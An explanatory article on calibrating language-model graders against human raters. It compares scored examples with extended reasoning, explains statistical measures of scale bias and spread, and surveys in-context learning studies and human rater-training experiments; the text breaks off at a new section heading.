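# Anchors versus deliberation in calibrating model-based graders

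## What calibration, anchors and deliberation mean for a grader

A model-based grader, also called an LLM judge, is a large language model (LLM) that assigns scores or verdicts to other work, such as a school essay, a mathematical proof, a chatbot's answer, or the log of what another model did during a task. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, compares model-based graders with two older kinds. Code-based graders are fast and cheap but brittle, and human graders are the gold standard but slow and expensive. Model-based graders can handle open-ended work at scale, though Anthropic says they need to be calibrated against human graders.

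A model-based grader may need calibration even if it reads work well, because it can use the rating scale differently from the people it stands in for, for example by awarding sevens where teachers award fours. A designer can give the grader anchors, which are fixed points such as example essays with the marks they received, or ask for deliberation, which means more thinking before the score. One hypothesis is that anchors correct the grader's use of the scale and deliberation does not. Frame-of-reference training, which teaches human raters a shared standard through definitions, examples, practice and feedback, is based on a similar idea.

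The hypothesis is hard to test because several popular measures of a grader's quality give the same result whether or not its scale is wrong. Many studies also don't compare the grader with people at all. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of papers on language generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model as judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

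Graders work in a few standard formats. In pointwise grading, the model scores a single item, for instance from 1 to 5. In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two items. In binary grading, it returns a pass or a fail. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, reserves the word "autograder" for pointwise grading and notes that pairwise grading is of limited use where no pair exists or where the size of the difference matters. One method in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) is a hybrid, in which the model scores both texts in a single prompt. The study ran the prompt once with the texts in each order and averaged the two runs to offset any preference for the text in a given position.

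The grading format determines how much of a scale a grader can get wrong. A pairwise grader only expresses preferences, so it has no level to set. A pass/fail grader has one cut-off, which can be too high or too low. A pointwise grader can misuse a whole range of scores.

### Level, spread and order

Suppose people give five essays the scores 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a model gives the same essays 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5 and 8. The model has put the essays in the right order, and the relative distances between them are also right. But its average score is 7, compared with the human average of 4, and its scores span two points instead of four.

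This model has perfect discrimination, the ability to tell better work from worse whatever numbers it uses. But it has poor scale calibration, which is agreement with the target raters on the level and spread of scores as well as their order. It lacks the raters' scoring convention, the rule for which quality earns which score. That rule isn't in the essays, which is one reason to suspect that thinking longer about them may not change the model's scale.

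Psychologists separated these things long before language models existed. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that preceded a well-known article of 1955, took up studies in which one person predicts how others will answer a questionnaire. Researchers were summing the prediction errors into a single accuracy score and reading it as insight or empathy. Cronbach showed algebraically that the squared error breaks into four components. Dickinson (1986), in *Performance Ratings*, restated them for people who rate job performance, and they carry over easily to a teacher who marks a class on, say, grammar and argument:

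- Elevation is the gap between the teacher's overall average and the correct overall average.
- Differential elevation is error about which pupils are better overall, and by how much.
- Stereotype accuracy concerns the class as a whole: whether it is stronger in grammar than in argument.
- Differential accuracy concerns the individual profile, such as a pupil whose argument is unusually good for someone with that grammar.

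According to Dickinson, promotions depend on differential elevation, the choice of training for a whole group on stereotype accuracy, and individual feedback on differential accuracy. Cronbach holds that elevation mostly reflects how a rater uses the scale: "Each person using a scale forms his own frame of reference". However, the rater-training study *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs* found that in many cases the components obscured underlying patterns of accuracy.

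With one score per essay, only elevation and differential elevation apply. The model's errors on the five essays are 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2, with a mean square of 9.5. Elevation, the square of the mean error of 3, accounts for 9 of that. The remaining 0.5 is differential elevation. Cronbach's formula calculates it as the variance of the model's scores, plus the variance of the human scores, minus twice the product of the two standard deviations and the correlation, which here is 0.5 + 2 − 2. The model orders the essays correctly, so this 0.5 comes entirely from the narrow spread of its scores.

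Cronbach also showed that a judge minimizes squared error when the standard deviation of the scores equals the true standard deviation multiplied by the correlation between judgement and truth. If a class's IQs have a standard deviation of 16 and a teacher's guesses correlate 0.4 with them, the guesses should have a standard deviation of only 6.4. A judge with no ability to discriminate does best by giving everybody the average. Minimizing error therefore conflicts with making a grader copy the human distribution, and a grader can reduce its error by moving its scores toward the middle of the scale without getting better at judging the work.

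The same report describes what may be an early experiment with anchors. Lorge and Diamond asked judges to estimate what proportion of people would pass various test items, then told them the true difficulty of a few. The correlation between the poorest judges' estimates and the truth rose from 0.56 to 0.73, while the best judges' rose only from 0.73 to 0.77. Cronbach cites this as a sign that poor judges lack a reference level. But correlation doesn't measure whether estimates are too high or too low overall, so these figures show that the poor judges got better at ordering the items, not whether their overall level also improved.

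In another common sense, a grader is "calibrated" if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Wang and colleagues use the word this way, and test it with the mean squared error between the strength of a model's preference and the human verdict (the Brier score, when the verdict is all-or-nothing). A grader could pass that test perfectly and still give a 7 to work that deserves a 4.

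### Which measures can detect a shifted scale

Correlation is the usual measure of how well a model's scores match a human marker's. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for ranks. Neither changes if you add three points to every score in one set or halve the gaps between those scores. In *Statistical Methods for Assessing Agreement Between Two Methods of Clinical Measurement* (1986), Bland and Altman called correlation misleading as a test of whether one instrument can replace another. The same objection applies when a model replaces a human marker.

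Accuracy at picking the better item has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues award one point when the model scores the human-preferred text higher, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise, so a shift applied to both texts cancels out. A narrow spread can still lower accuracy by producing ties. If the model in the example had to round to whole numbers, two of the ten possible pairs would tie and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 90%. When Wang and colleagues took each model's most likely score on a nine-point scale, they recorded ties in 17% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 35% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

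Two simpler measures, signed bias and mean absolute error (MAE), do respond to the level of the scores. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports both alongside the correlations. Signed bias is the average of the grader's score minus the human score, so a positive value means the grader is generous on average. MAE is the average size of the difference, ignoring its sign. Some studies divide MAE by the length of the scale or the marks available and call the result normalised or fractional MAE. Bias alone can mislead because a grader that is generous to weak work and harsh to strong work may have a bias of zero.

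Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both equal 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Quadratic weighted kappa, the version common in essay scoring, squares each difference, so a three-point miss counts nine times as much as a one-point miss. It computes chance disagreement by pairing one rater's scores with the other's at random. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) presents alpha as a general coefficient for any set of observers, judges or instruments. Alpha pools all the scores before computing chance disagreement, and its interval form also squares differences.

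The table applies all of these to the five essays. The middle column subtracts 3 from each of the model's scores, which corrects the level but leaves the spread too narrow. The last column shows a different grader that assigns the human scores in reverse order: 6, 5, 4, 3, 2.

| Measure | Model as it stands | Model minus 3 points | Human scores in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (Pearson or Spearman) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
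| Picks the better essay | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Signed bias | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.17 | 0.80 | −1 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | −0.22 | 0.82 | −0.80 |

If researchers reported only the top two rows of the table, subtracting three points would appear to have achieved nothing. If they reported only MAE, the backwards grader would look better than the original model, even though it would be the wrong choice for finding the best essays. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) use a reversed set of marks to make this point in their study of physics marking, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, and report both kinds of measure throughout. They also plot calibration curves, which show the average model mark against the average human mark in each part of the scale. These curves help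 readers assess spread, which no row of the table isolates.

Kappa and alpha combine level, spread and order, so a low value does not show which of them is the problem. Reading them alongside a correlation helps. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three models judge the same 200 samples. On some metrics the judges agreed poorly, and the rank correlations were about as low as the alphas. The judges disagreed about the work itself, so aligning their scales would not have fixed the disagreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses both kinds of measure in sequence, considering a judge's kappa only if its correlation with the human consensus is at least 0.80. The model in the example would easily meet that correlation threshold.

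The reverse pattern, good ranking with a bad scale, occurs in real data. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares a model with a human rater who did not know the hypotheses, on 20 pairs of raw and cleaned-up code samples. The two agreed fairly well on ranking (a Spearman correlation of 0.77), but the gap between raw and cleaned-up code was 2.8 times as large in the model's scores as in the human's. One rater and 20 pairs are too few to show which was right, but the choice between them greatly changes the estimate of how much the clean-up helped.

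A grader's level can also be estimated directly. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fits a Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing, in which each rating depends on how hateful the comment is, how demanding the question is and how severe the rater is. This gives a severity estimate for each rater that is separate from the comments they saw. All nine language models in the study were less severe than the median human, which here means they were more likely to call the same comment hateful.

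For pass/fail verdicts, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by the share of correct responses it accepts and the share of incorrect ones it rejects. In one illustration, a judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct responses and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones. If half the responses are truly correct, that judge will on average pass 60% of them, and if 90% are correct, it will pass 84%. As with a compressed scoring scale, the measured pass rate varies less than the true one, and the two match only at 75%.

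Vaugrante and Hagendorff measure the direction of such errors by leniency, the share of a judge's mistakes in which it wrongly passed an item. This measure is useful because it is independent of accuracy, but it can rest on very few cases. Their judges averaged 96.5% accuracy on 600 items, or about 21 mistakes each.

### Kinds of anchor and kinds of deliberation

Anchors come in three main forms, which differ in how much of the scoring convention they convey. A reference answer is a model solution for comparison. It shows what full marks look like, but not how much credit a half-right derivation gets. A level description describes work at a given score. The rubrics in the RAND study have one for every possible score, which covers the whole scale, but the grader still has to interpret words like "competent" or "adequate". A scored example is a piece of work shown with the score it received,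 so it provides one real point on the human scale. In the five-essay case, two scored examples would be enough to recover the whole conversion (double the model's score and subtract 10), although real scores are noisy and would require more.

Scored examples need to be chosen with some care. Vaugrante and Hagendorff picked sentences on which their annotators largely agreed and whose average rating was close to a marked point on the scale. No sentence averaged 7, so they used sentences averaging 6.7 or higher to represent the maximum. A scored example can also serve as a reference answer. For instance, Prometheus, a family of grading models that Dev and colleagues used as a baseline, takes as input a reference response that would earn the top score.

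Checklists are a borderline case. A list of criteria directs the grader's attention to features of the work without fixing how much each is worth. But when the score is the number of items satisfied, as in one of the RAND methods, the counting rule supplies the convention.

"Anchor" also has a separate statistical meaning. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) uses "anchor set" for a small batch of human-labeled items used to fit a conversion from the model's raw scores to human ones. The method matches percentiles: a score at the model's 80th percentile becomes the score at the human 80th percentile. The model itself doesn't change. The conversion can correct the scale, but it can't fix the order of two essays that the model ranked wrongly.

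Deliberation is just as varied. In chain-of-thought grading, the model writes out its reasoning before the score; Wang and colleagues asked for a brief explanation. Newer models have a setting that controls how much they reason internally, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared the low and medium settings. Several models can also debate a verdict. Human raters can talk to each other, and Picardi's *The Effect of Multi-Rater Consensus on Performance Rating Accuracy* separated talking from having to agree. Its 96 participants watched a video of teams solving a problem and rated the team members under one of three conditions: consensus, discussion without consensus, or neither. Picardi measured accuracy using Cronbach's components.

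Experiments do not always test anchors and deliberation separately. The longest prompt in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study adds descriptions of the score levels, more examples and a step-by-step reasoning procedure, so we cannot attribute a difference between that prompt and the shortest one to any one of these additions. Their comparison of reasoning settings is cleaner, but every judge in it already had the verified correct answer, so it tests what reasoning adds to an anchor and not whether reasoning can replace one.

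An anchor here also differs from the anchoring bias that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1974. In their best-known demonstration, a rigged wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65, and people then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimates were 25 and 45, respectively, even though the wheel carried no information about the answer. A scored example does carry information, so a grader should move towards it. But a model that merely drifted towards the numbers in its prompt would also look recalibrated if those numbers were right. Wrong anchors can distinguish drift from recalibration. When Yeadon and colleagues gave models false solutions to physics questions, the models' marks moved further from the human ones, but the order of the responses held up.

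## Theory: why reasoning may not fix a scale and examples may

A grader has to read a piece of work and then turn that reading into a number, and either step can go wrong without the other. A simple model separates them. Give each essay a true quality q, by the standards of the teachers whose marks the grader should match. The grader perceives q + e, where e is a random error that averages zero, and reports

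score = a + b × (q + e)

The constant a sets the level of the scores, and b sets how far apart the grader places better and worse work. The teachers have constants of their own, so they give the same essay A + B × q. (Teachers make random errors too, but these only add noise to the comparison.)

The usual measures depend on different parts of this model:

- Signed bias is (a − A) + (b − B) × the average of q. The error e doesn't appear in it.
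- The correlation with the teachers' marks is the standard deviation of q divided by the standard deviation of q + e. Neither a nor b appears in it.
- Mean squared error is the bias squared, plus (b − B)² × the variance of q, plus b² × the variance of e.

If longer reasoning helps a grader follow an argument or spot a mistake, it shrinks e. That raises the correlation and reduces the last part of the squared error, but it does not change a or b.

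If we measure the five essays' quality in the teachers' own marks, then A = 0 and B = 1, and the model's scores of 6 to 8 imply a = 5 and b = 0.5. Suppose the model also misreads essays, with an error variance of 1. Its correlation with the teachers would be about 0.82 and its mean squared error 9.75. Perfect reading would raise the correlation to 1 but reduce the mean squared error only to 9.5. It would also make the model's scores less spread out, because misreadings add variance. Their standard deviation would fall from 0.87 to 0.71, further below the teachers' 1.41.

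In real model judges too, closer agreement with humans on order doesn't always come with a closer match in spread. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human raters of answers in Indian languages. On a rubric of checkable requirements, the models' scores correlated 0.42 with those of individual raters, not far below the 0.47 between raters, but had only 69% of the human spread. On two rubrics that were more subjective, the models' spread was closer to the human one, at 73% and 78%, but the correlations fell to 0.21 and 0.24.

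### Recovering the raters' scale from examples

The conversion for the five essays (double the model's score and subtract 10) can be worked out from any two of them. For example, the model on its own would give 6 and 7.5 to the essays that the teachers marked 2 and 5. A gap of 1.5 points on the model's scale therefore corresponds to 3 points on the teachers' scale, so the slope is 2. Doubling the model's 6 gives 12, so the conversion must subtract 10 to reach the teachers' 2. In general, the slope is B/b and the constant is A − a × B/b.

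One example isn't enough to fix the scale, because it doesn't show how widely the model spreads its marks. The essay that the teachers marked 4 and the model would mark 7 shows only that the model marks 3 points too high at that quality.

This derivation shows that the examples contain the information, but it doesn't show that a language model will use it, and it ignores noise. If each teacher's mark carries a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the slope from those two essays has a standard deviation of about 0.94 around its true value of 2. Using the weakest and strongest essays instead, which the model scores 6 and 8, reduces that to 0.71, so examples should lie far apart on the scale.

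The conversion may also be curved, for instance if teachers hardly ever award top marks. *Quantiles, Not Points* sorts the corrections in this literature into straight lines, curves constrained only to keep the scores in order, and fully flexible maps. Flexible maps need more data. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, fitted a straight line and a flexible neural correction to the same judge. With 100 scored anchors, the straight line reproduced the target distribution of scores about twice as well. With 1,500, the flexible correction did better on every measure, because the judge's scores had an S-shaped distortion that no straight line can remove.

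Fixing the scale does not help a grader that judges items poorly. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares LLM judges with ratings from workers. Correcting the scores with an order-preserving curve cut the judges' average bias to 0.003 or less, but when the study applied a pass mark to the corrected scores, the share of items that passed was still wrong by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Fitting the pass rate directly reduced the overall error to 0.1 points or less, but a constant that ignored the judge did about as well. A better scale could reveal little good judgement because the judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in the workers' ratings.

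### Why a reasoning trace cannot supply a missing convention

Suppose two schools set the same essay question and use the same rubric, but teachers at the second school give every essay two points more than teachers at the first. Without examples, a grader receives the same prompt for both schools, so it can't treat them differently. Whatever score it gives an essay, its errors against the two schools' marks add up to at least two points, so its average error is at least one point, however long it reasons. The grader could infer which convention applies from a single essay marked by the right school.

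A reasoning trace depends only on the prompt, the model's weights and the random draws that pick each word. The random draws are independent of the teachers' convention, so the trace can't carry any information about that convention beyond what the prompt and weights already contain. In the notation of information theory, I(C; R | X, W) = 0, where C is the convention, R the reasoning, X the prompt and W the weights. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem that computation on data cannot increase the information the data contain about something else.

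The same limit applies to sampling a model many times and averaging, and to a debate between copies of one model. A debate between different models is a slightly different case, because each model has its own weights, which may encode different information about how people mark. The limit does not apply to a grader that can search the web or open a file of past marks, because it takes in new evidence while it works.

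The theorem implies that reasoning can't add information, though it can still help a grader use the information it has. The answer to a long multiplication is determined by the question, but most people need paper to work it out. Likewise, if a rubric deducts one mark for every missing step in a proof, the convention is in the prompt, and a grader may need to reason carefully to apply it. The argument rules out reasoning as a solution only when neither the prompt nor the weights contain the convention.

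### Where the argument gives way

A model may have seen the scale in training. Large public exams publish marking guides and sample answers, and reasoning before scoring might help a grader recall them. But examples can still help when the scale is public. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), which is mainly about admissions interviews, also tests Llama 4 on ASAP, a public collection of school essays that researchers have used for years and that the model may have seen in training. On one essay question, quadratic weighted kappa was 0.503 without examples and 0.663 with three scored examples. Kappa can't show whether the examples improved the model's use of the scale or its ordering of the essays.

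Reasoning can also move the average score when the grader's errors don't average to zero. Suppose a quick reading of the five essays misses flaws worth two of the teachers' marks in each one. A slower reading that finds them lowers perceived quality by 2 and, because b is 0.5, lowers every score by 1. A bias of +3 would become +2. This happens only because the model has become better at finding flaws, though a researcher could easily mistake it for recalibration. The same change would make a harsh grader harsher, and it would move any grader away from teachers who overlook the same flaws.

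Hedging complicates the prediction about spread. Cronbach's result on minimizing squared error implies that an unsure grader should keep its scores near the middle. If a model does this, its b depends on its uncertainty, and reasoning that makes it surer will spread its scores out. In a sense this would correct the scale, but it can't correct a wrong average, and the grader still needs some source for its idea of the middle.

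Some evidence from education suggests that these exceptions matter. *Elmes* (2026) reports that requiring models to write out an analysis before scoring lowered the variance of their scores, as a smaller e would. The effect of the written analysis on alignment with human experts varied by model, but alignment improved substantially for GPT-4.1. Expert-scored examples reduced the mean deviation by 20% for both Claude and GPT-4.1. Reasoning can therefore improve agreement with people in some cases, even if the model of scoring is right.

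The constants a and b can also change with the prompt, even for the same language model. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) had five models score texts on three tasks while changing only the format, range or sign of the rating scale. After conversion to a common range, the scores moved by about 0.10 on average, and about a fifth of the texts changed category. A correction fitted under one prompt may therefore fail under another, and an instruction to reason step by step also changes the prompt. It could shift the model's scale in either direction, and any move closer to the raters' scale would be luck.

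Finally, an example helps only if its score comes from the people whose scale the grader should match. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested a technique they call calibration context. Before GPT-5.4 scored a response, they showed it another response with a score out of ten, but GPT-5.4 had produced that score too. In the five-essay case, this would be like showing the model an essay that the teachers marked 4 with the model's own 7 beside it. The example would give the model no information about the teachers' scale because it only repeats the model's own.

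Lail and Markham measured how often the judge gave the best of four responses the highest score. The self-scored examples raised this from 71.7% to between 72.4% and 73.8%, and an example from an unrelated category of question worked about as well as one from the same category. When they averaged eight scores per response, the example made almost no difference (81.7% with it and 81.5% without). This fits the idea that the example only reduced variation between calls, which averaging also does. They kept reasoning switched off throughout, and they describe reasoning as another way to reduce variance. Their measure compares responses with each other, so it couldn't have detected a shift of the whole scale.

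### How people judge against a context

The scoring model treats the teachers' A and B as given, but psychologists have long argued that people build such constants from whatever else they are judging. In range-frequency theory, which Parducci sets out in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, a judgement is a compromise:

J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R is the item's position in the range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, F is the share of items it outranks, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. An essay exactly halfway between the worst and the best in its class might outrank 80% of the others in a weak class but only 20% in a strong one. With equal weights, J is 0.65 in the weak class and 0.35 in the strong one, which correspond to scores of 4.9 and 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 7.

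Parducci tested the theory by having participants turn over cards to win small sums and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly sums near the top of that range, and another won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. Both groups averaged 14 cents. The theory predicted mean ratings of 4.5 and 3.5, and the actual means were 4.5 and 3.4.

If teachers mark like this, their scale partly depends on the set of essays they are marking. A model that sees one essay at a time can't compare it with the rest of the set, so it has to rely on some standard from training. Scored examples would convey the teachers' scale, but a batch of unscored essays might convey some of it too, because it would show the range of quality and how many essays fall in each part of that range. The frequency term can also make the conversion nonlinear, in which case two scored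 examples wouldn't be enough to recover it.

Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, went further and proposed that people don't use a stored scale at all. They analysed data from 119 students, who heard one tone at a time from a set of six, eight or ten and had to give its number. The students were excellent at telling whether a tone was higher or lower than the previous one, getting this wrong in only 1.2% of responses. But they used the scale poorly, with answers that carried only about 1.3 to 1.5 bits of information, equivalent to identifying two or three tones perfectly.

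The proposed explanation is a relative judgement model. Leaving out interference from earlier tones, it is

response = correct answer to the last item + perceived difference ÷ λ + noise

The last correct answer works as an anchor. The constant λ, which Stewart and Matthews (2009) call an exchange rate in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, is the size of difference that corresponds to one step on the response scale. It does the same job as the slope in the essay conversion. Stewart and Matthews note that even purely relative judges can learn an uneven scale from a few labelled items. Someone who hears a "1", then a much louder "2", then a slightly louder "3" knows roughly how the labels are spaced. They also describe an experiment from the 2005 paper in which participants occasionally received a false answer. Participants who were told that the third-highest tone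 was number 4 became more likely to call the next one up number 5.

In the model, participants who aren't told the correct answer use their own last response instead, as Lail and Markham's grader used its own earlier score. When Stewart and colleagues simulated this for ten tones, errors carried over from one response to the next. The information that responses carried about the current tone fell from 1.23 bits to 0.73, and the influence of the previous response rose from 0.05 bits to 0.82.

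The theory is contested. Brown, Marley and Lacouture found that people are more accurate after large jumps between tones and argued that the model could predict this only by getting other results wrong. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict the effect but underestimates its size. Later experiments in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* also produced evidence against the theory. In rival accounts, people remember labelled items and respond according to how similar the new item is to them. The dispute has limited bearing on the choice between anchors and deliberation, because whether people compare an item with the last one or with a store of memories, they learn the correct labels from outside, not by studying the current item for longer.

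### What examples convey to a language model

A language model might not use the scores in its examples the way the derivation assumes. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested 12 models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 labelled examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Performance typically fell further, by 3 to 16 points, when the example inputs were replaced with unrelated text. For models that predicted the label directly, replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how to format an answer.

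If graders work the same way, example essays marked from 2 to 6 would teach a model only that range. That could still lower the average score it gives to about the right level, even without the model learning which essay deserves which mark.

But most of those tasks were familiar, such as deciding whether a review is positive. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes task recognition, in which examples help a model identify a mapping it already has, from task learning, in which it learns a new one. Random labels do little harm to task recognition, but applying a school's private marking convention requires task learning.

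Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, showed that models can learn a new labelling task from examples in the prompt. They gave models private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked who had written each one. No training data could have contained the answers, yet the models learned to do better than chance. Kossen and colleagues also repeated the random-label test, measuring both accuracy and the probability that models gave to the correct label. With random labels, the largest model, LLaMa-2-70B, did worse on all nine tasks. They suggest that Min and colleagues missed much of the effect because they relied on accuracy, mostly used smaller models and kept the number of examples fixed. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) adds that random labels substantially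 harm performance on most datasets when the examples closely resemble the item being labelled.

Overriding a model's prior is a harder test for examples. A designer may want competent essays to get a 4 when the model strongly tends to give them a 7. Researchers have studied an extreme version of this conflict by flipping labels, so that "positive" means negative. Kossen and colleagues found that performance levelled off before models fully adopted the flipped labels, and that the examples nearest the question had the most influence. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a contest between the model's prior and the examples, and its subtitle states that small models cannot flip their labels.

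More encouragingly, every model in the flipped-label tests of *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) learned the new mapping to some extent. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also got models to flip labels, though this took many more examples than getting them to adopt a persona. But in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), examples alone worked badly with flipped labels, and further training of the model's weights worked better. Changing a marking scale should be easier than flipping labels because the order of the essays stays the same, but a handful of examples may still move a grader only part of the way to the new scale.

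*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes in detail how three models with three to four billion parameters look up labels in a prompt. The models sorted sentences into two classes with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". Each label in the prompt stores its own identity and the class of the sentence before it. When the model reaches a new sentence, other components match its class against the stored ones and copy the label that fits. Replacing a sentence with one from the other class changed the answer, but replacing it with another from the same class had almost no effect.

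A mechanism like this would copy the score of the most similar example, whereas the essay conversion requires interpolating between examples. Gao and Gao also found that the lookup switches on only when some label appears more than once, and three essays marked 2, 4 and 6 have no repeated score. We can't assume that large models grade essays this way, especially as numbers already have meanings that "foo" lacks, but both features are easy to test for.

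### Predictions that experiments can check

The table sets out what the theory predicts for a grader whose scale differs from the raters'.

| Change to the grader | Correlation with raters | Average score | Spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning reduces random misreading | Rises | Stays the same | Narrows, or widens if the grader was hedging |
| Reasoning finds flaws it used to miss | Usually rises | Falls | Depends on which work has the flaws |
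| Examples with the target raters' scores | Stays about the same | Moves to the raters' level | Moves to the raters' spread |
| Examples with the grader's own scores | Rises slightly, if at all | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Reasoning and examples can both lower a generous grader's average score, so we can't distinguish their effects by the drop in bias alone, but it helps to check which pieces of work score lower. Finding more flaws should lower the scores of flawed work only, while correcting the scale should also change the scores of work the grader had already read properly.

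A cleaner experiment would use two panels of raters, one strict and one lenient, who mark the same essays. Swapping one panel's examples for the other's should move the grader's scores by roughly the difference between the panels' scores. Without examples, extra reasoning can't make the grader match both panels, unless something else in the prompt identifies which panel to match. On a public scale, reasoning might bring the grader's average score closer to the raters' by helping the grader recall the standard.

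Shuffling the scores among the examples would test the explanation from Min and colleagues. If the grader's average moves just as far with shuffled scores, the grader has learned the range of marks and not the convention. Giving it unscored essays from the same pile would test whether context alone accounts for part of the effect, as range-frequency theory implies. If models look up scores instead of interpolating, their marks should cluster at the values in the examples, and repeating each value should make the examples more effective.

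## Rater-training experiments with people

Managers use the same rating form in different ways, and industrial psychologists have spent decades trying to correct this calibration problem through training. They have warned raters about bias, defined the qualities that matter, taught careful observation, and taught a shared standard with examples and feedback. Many experiments on this training compare raters' scores with experts' scores, so some can show whether the training changed how raters used the scale.

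### From warnings about bias to a shared standard

Rater error training, the oldest approach, teaches people to recognize common distortions in their ratings. One is leniency, or giving nearly everyone favourable ratings. Another is halo, where a general impression influences every rating, so a likeable employee scores well on both punctuality and technical skill. According to Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training on the Accuracy*, early trainers simply defined these errors and told people to avoid them. A 1975 workshop added practice ratings, but trainees learned from its feedback how prone they were to errors, not what score a performance deserved.

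Researchers assumed that less halo and leniency would mean greater accuracy. Before 1981, only three published studies of error training had tested this, and none found an improvement. In one, by Bernardin and Pence, accuracy sometimes fell. Stamoulis's explanation is that trainees had learned a new habit of giving lower scores and varying them from one quality to the next. That makes ratings worse when an employee really is good at everything. In the scoring model, raters warned about leniency know to lower the constant a, but not by how much.

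Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 as an alternative. It teaches raters which behaviour earns which score, and they meant it especially for raters whose standards differed from the organization's.

Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, and had them rate videotaped performances. The accuracy training taught raters to use the scale and to look for the behaviours it covers. It raised accuracy and reduced leniency. Error training reduced halo but affected neither leniency nor accuracy, and people given both kinds were less accurate than those given accuracy training alone. Later researchers built their frame-of-reference sessions on Pulakos's accuracy training protocol.

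A more recent experiment shows how little a warning can do to a rater's scale. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, had 85 Spanish psychology students rate an office worker's performance on video, using a scale from 1 to 9. Three experts had agreed on a score of 4.9. The students rated the worker before training, a few days later and a month after that. Their average scores were:

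| Training | Before | After | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame of reference, with definitions | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Observation | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Rater error | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| All of these | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| None | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The error-training group's average score on a quiz about rating biases, including leniency, rose from 2.7 to 7.7 out of 10, but its ratings remained 0.8 points too generous. Only the two groups with frame-of-reference training moved their ratings noticeably closer to the experts' ratings.

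These groups were small, with 15 to 19 students each, and the researchers formed them partly by availability instead of at random. Training lasted from two to thirteen hours, depending on the group. When Rosales Sánchez and colleagues repeated the experiment with 42 employees, both groups with frame-of-reference training again moved towards the experts, but only the group with all the training was significantly more accurate than the untrained one. The benefit also didn't extend to everything the students rated. On "citizenship", which covers things like helping colleagues, the experts gave 3.5 out of 7, while the frame-of-reference group was slightly too harsh, averaging 3.1 both before and after training.

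### What happens in a session

A typical frame-of-reference session takes about 45 minutes, although some versions last several hours. In a version that several experiments have used, students learn to rate executives who are role-playing a meeting with a subordinate:

1. The trainer hands out the rating scales and reads aloud the definition of each quality, such as decisiveness or leadership, and the descriptions attached to the scale.
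2. The trainer discusses behaviour that illustrates different levels. Stating the purpose of the meeting and asking for the employee's views are examples of leadership.
3. The trainees watch a practice video of someone who is above average on some qualities and below average on others, and rate that person.
4. The trainer writes everyone's ratings on a whiteboard, and the group discusses them.
5. The trainer reveals the target score for each quality and explains why the performance deserves it.

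The trainees then rate new videos on their own. The target scores come from experienced raters, who typically score each video separately and then agree on the final scores.

The last step provides the information that the essay conversion needed. A trainee who gave a 4 for decisiveness and learns that the target was 2.7 now has a score from each scale for the same performance. A practice video with five rated qualities gives five such pairs, at different points on the scale because the performance is better on some qualities than others.

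### Counterparts for model graders

Each kind of rater training resembles something that designers do to model graders.

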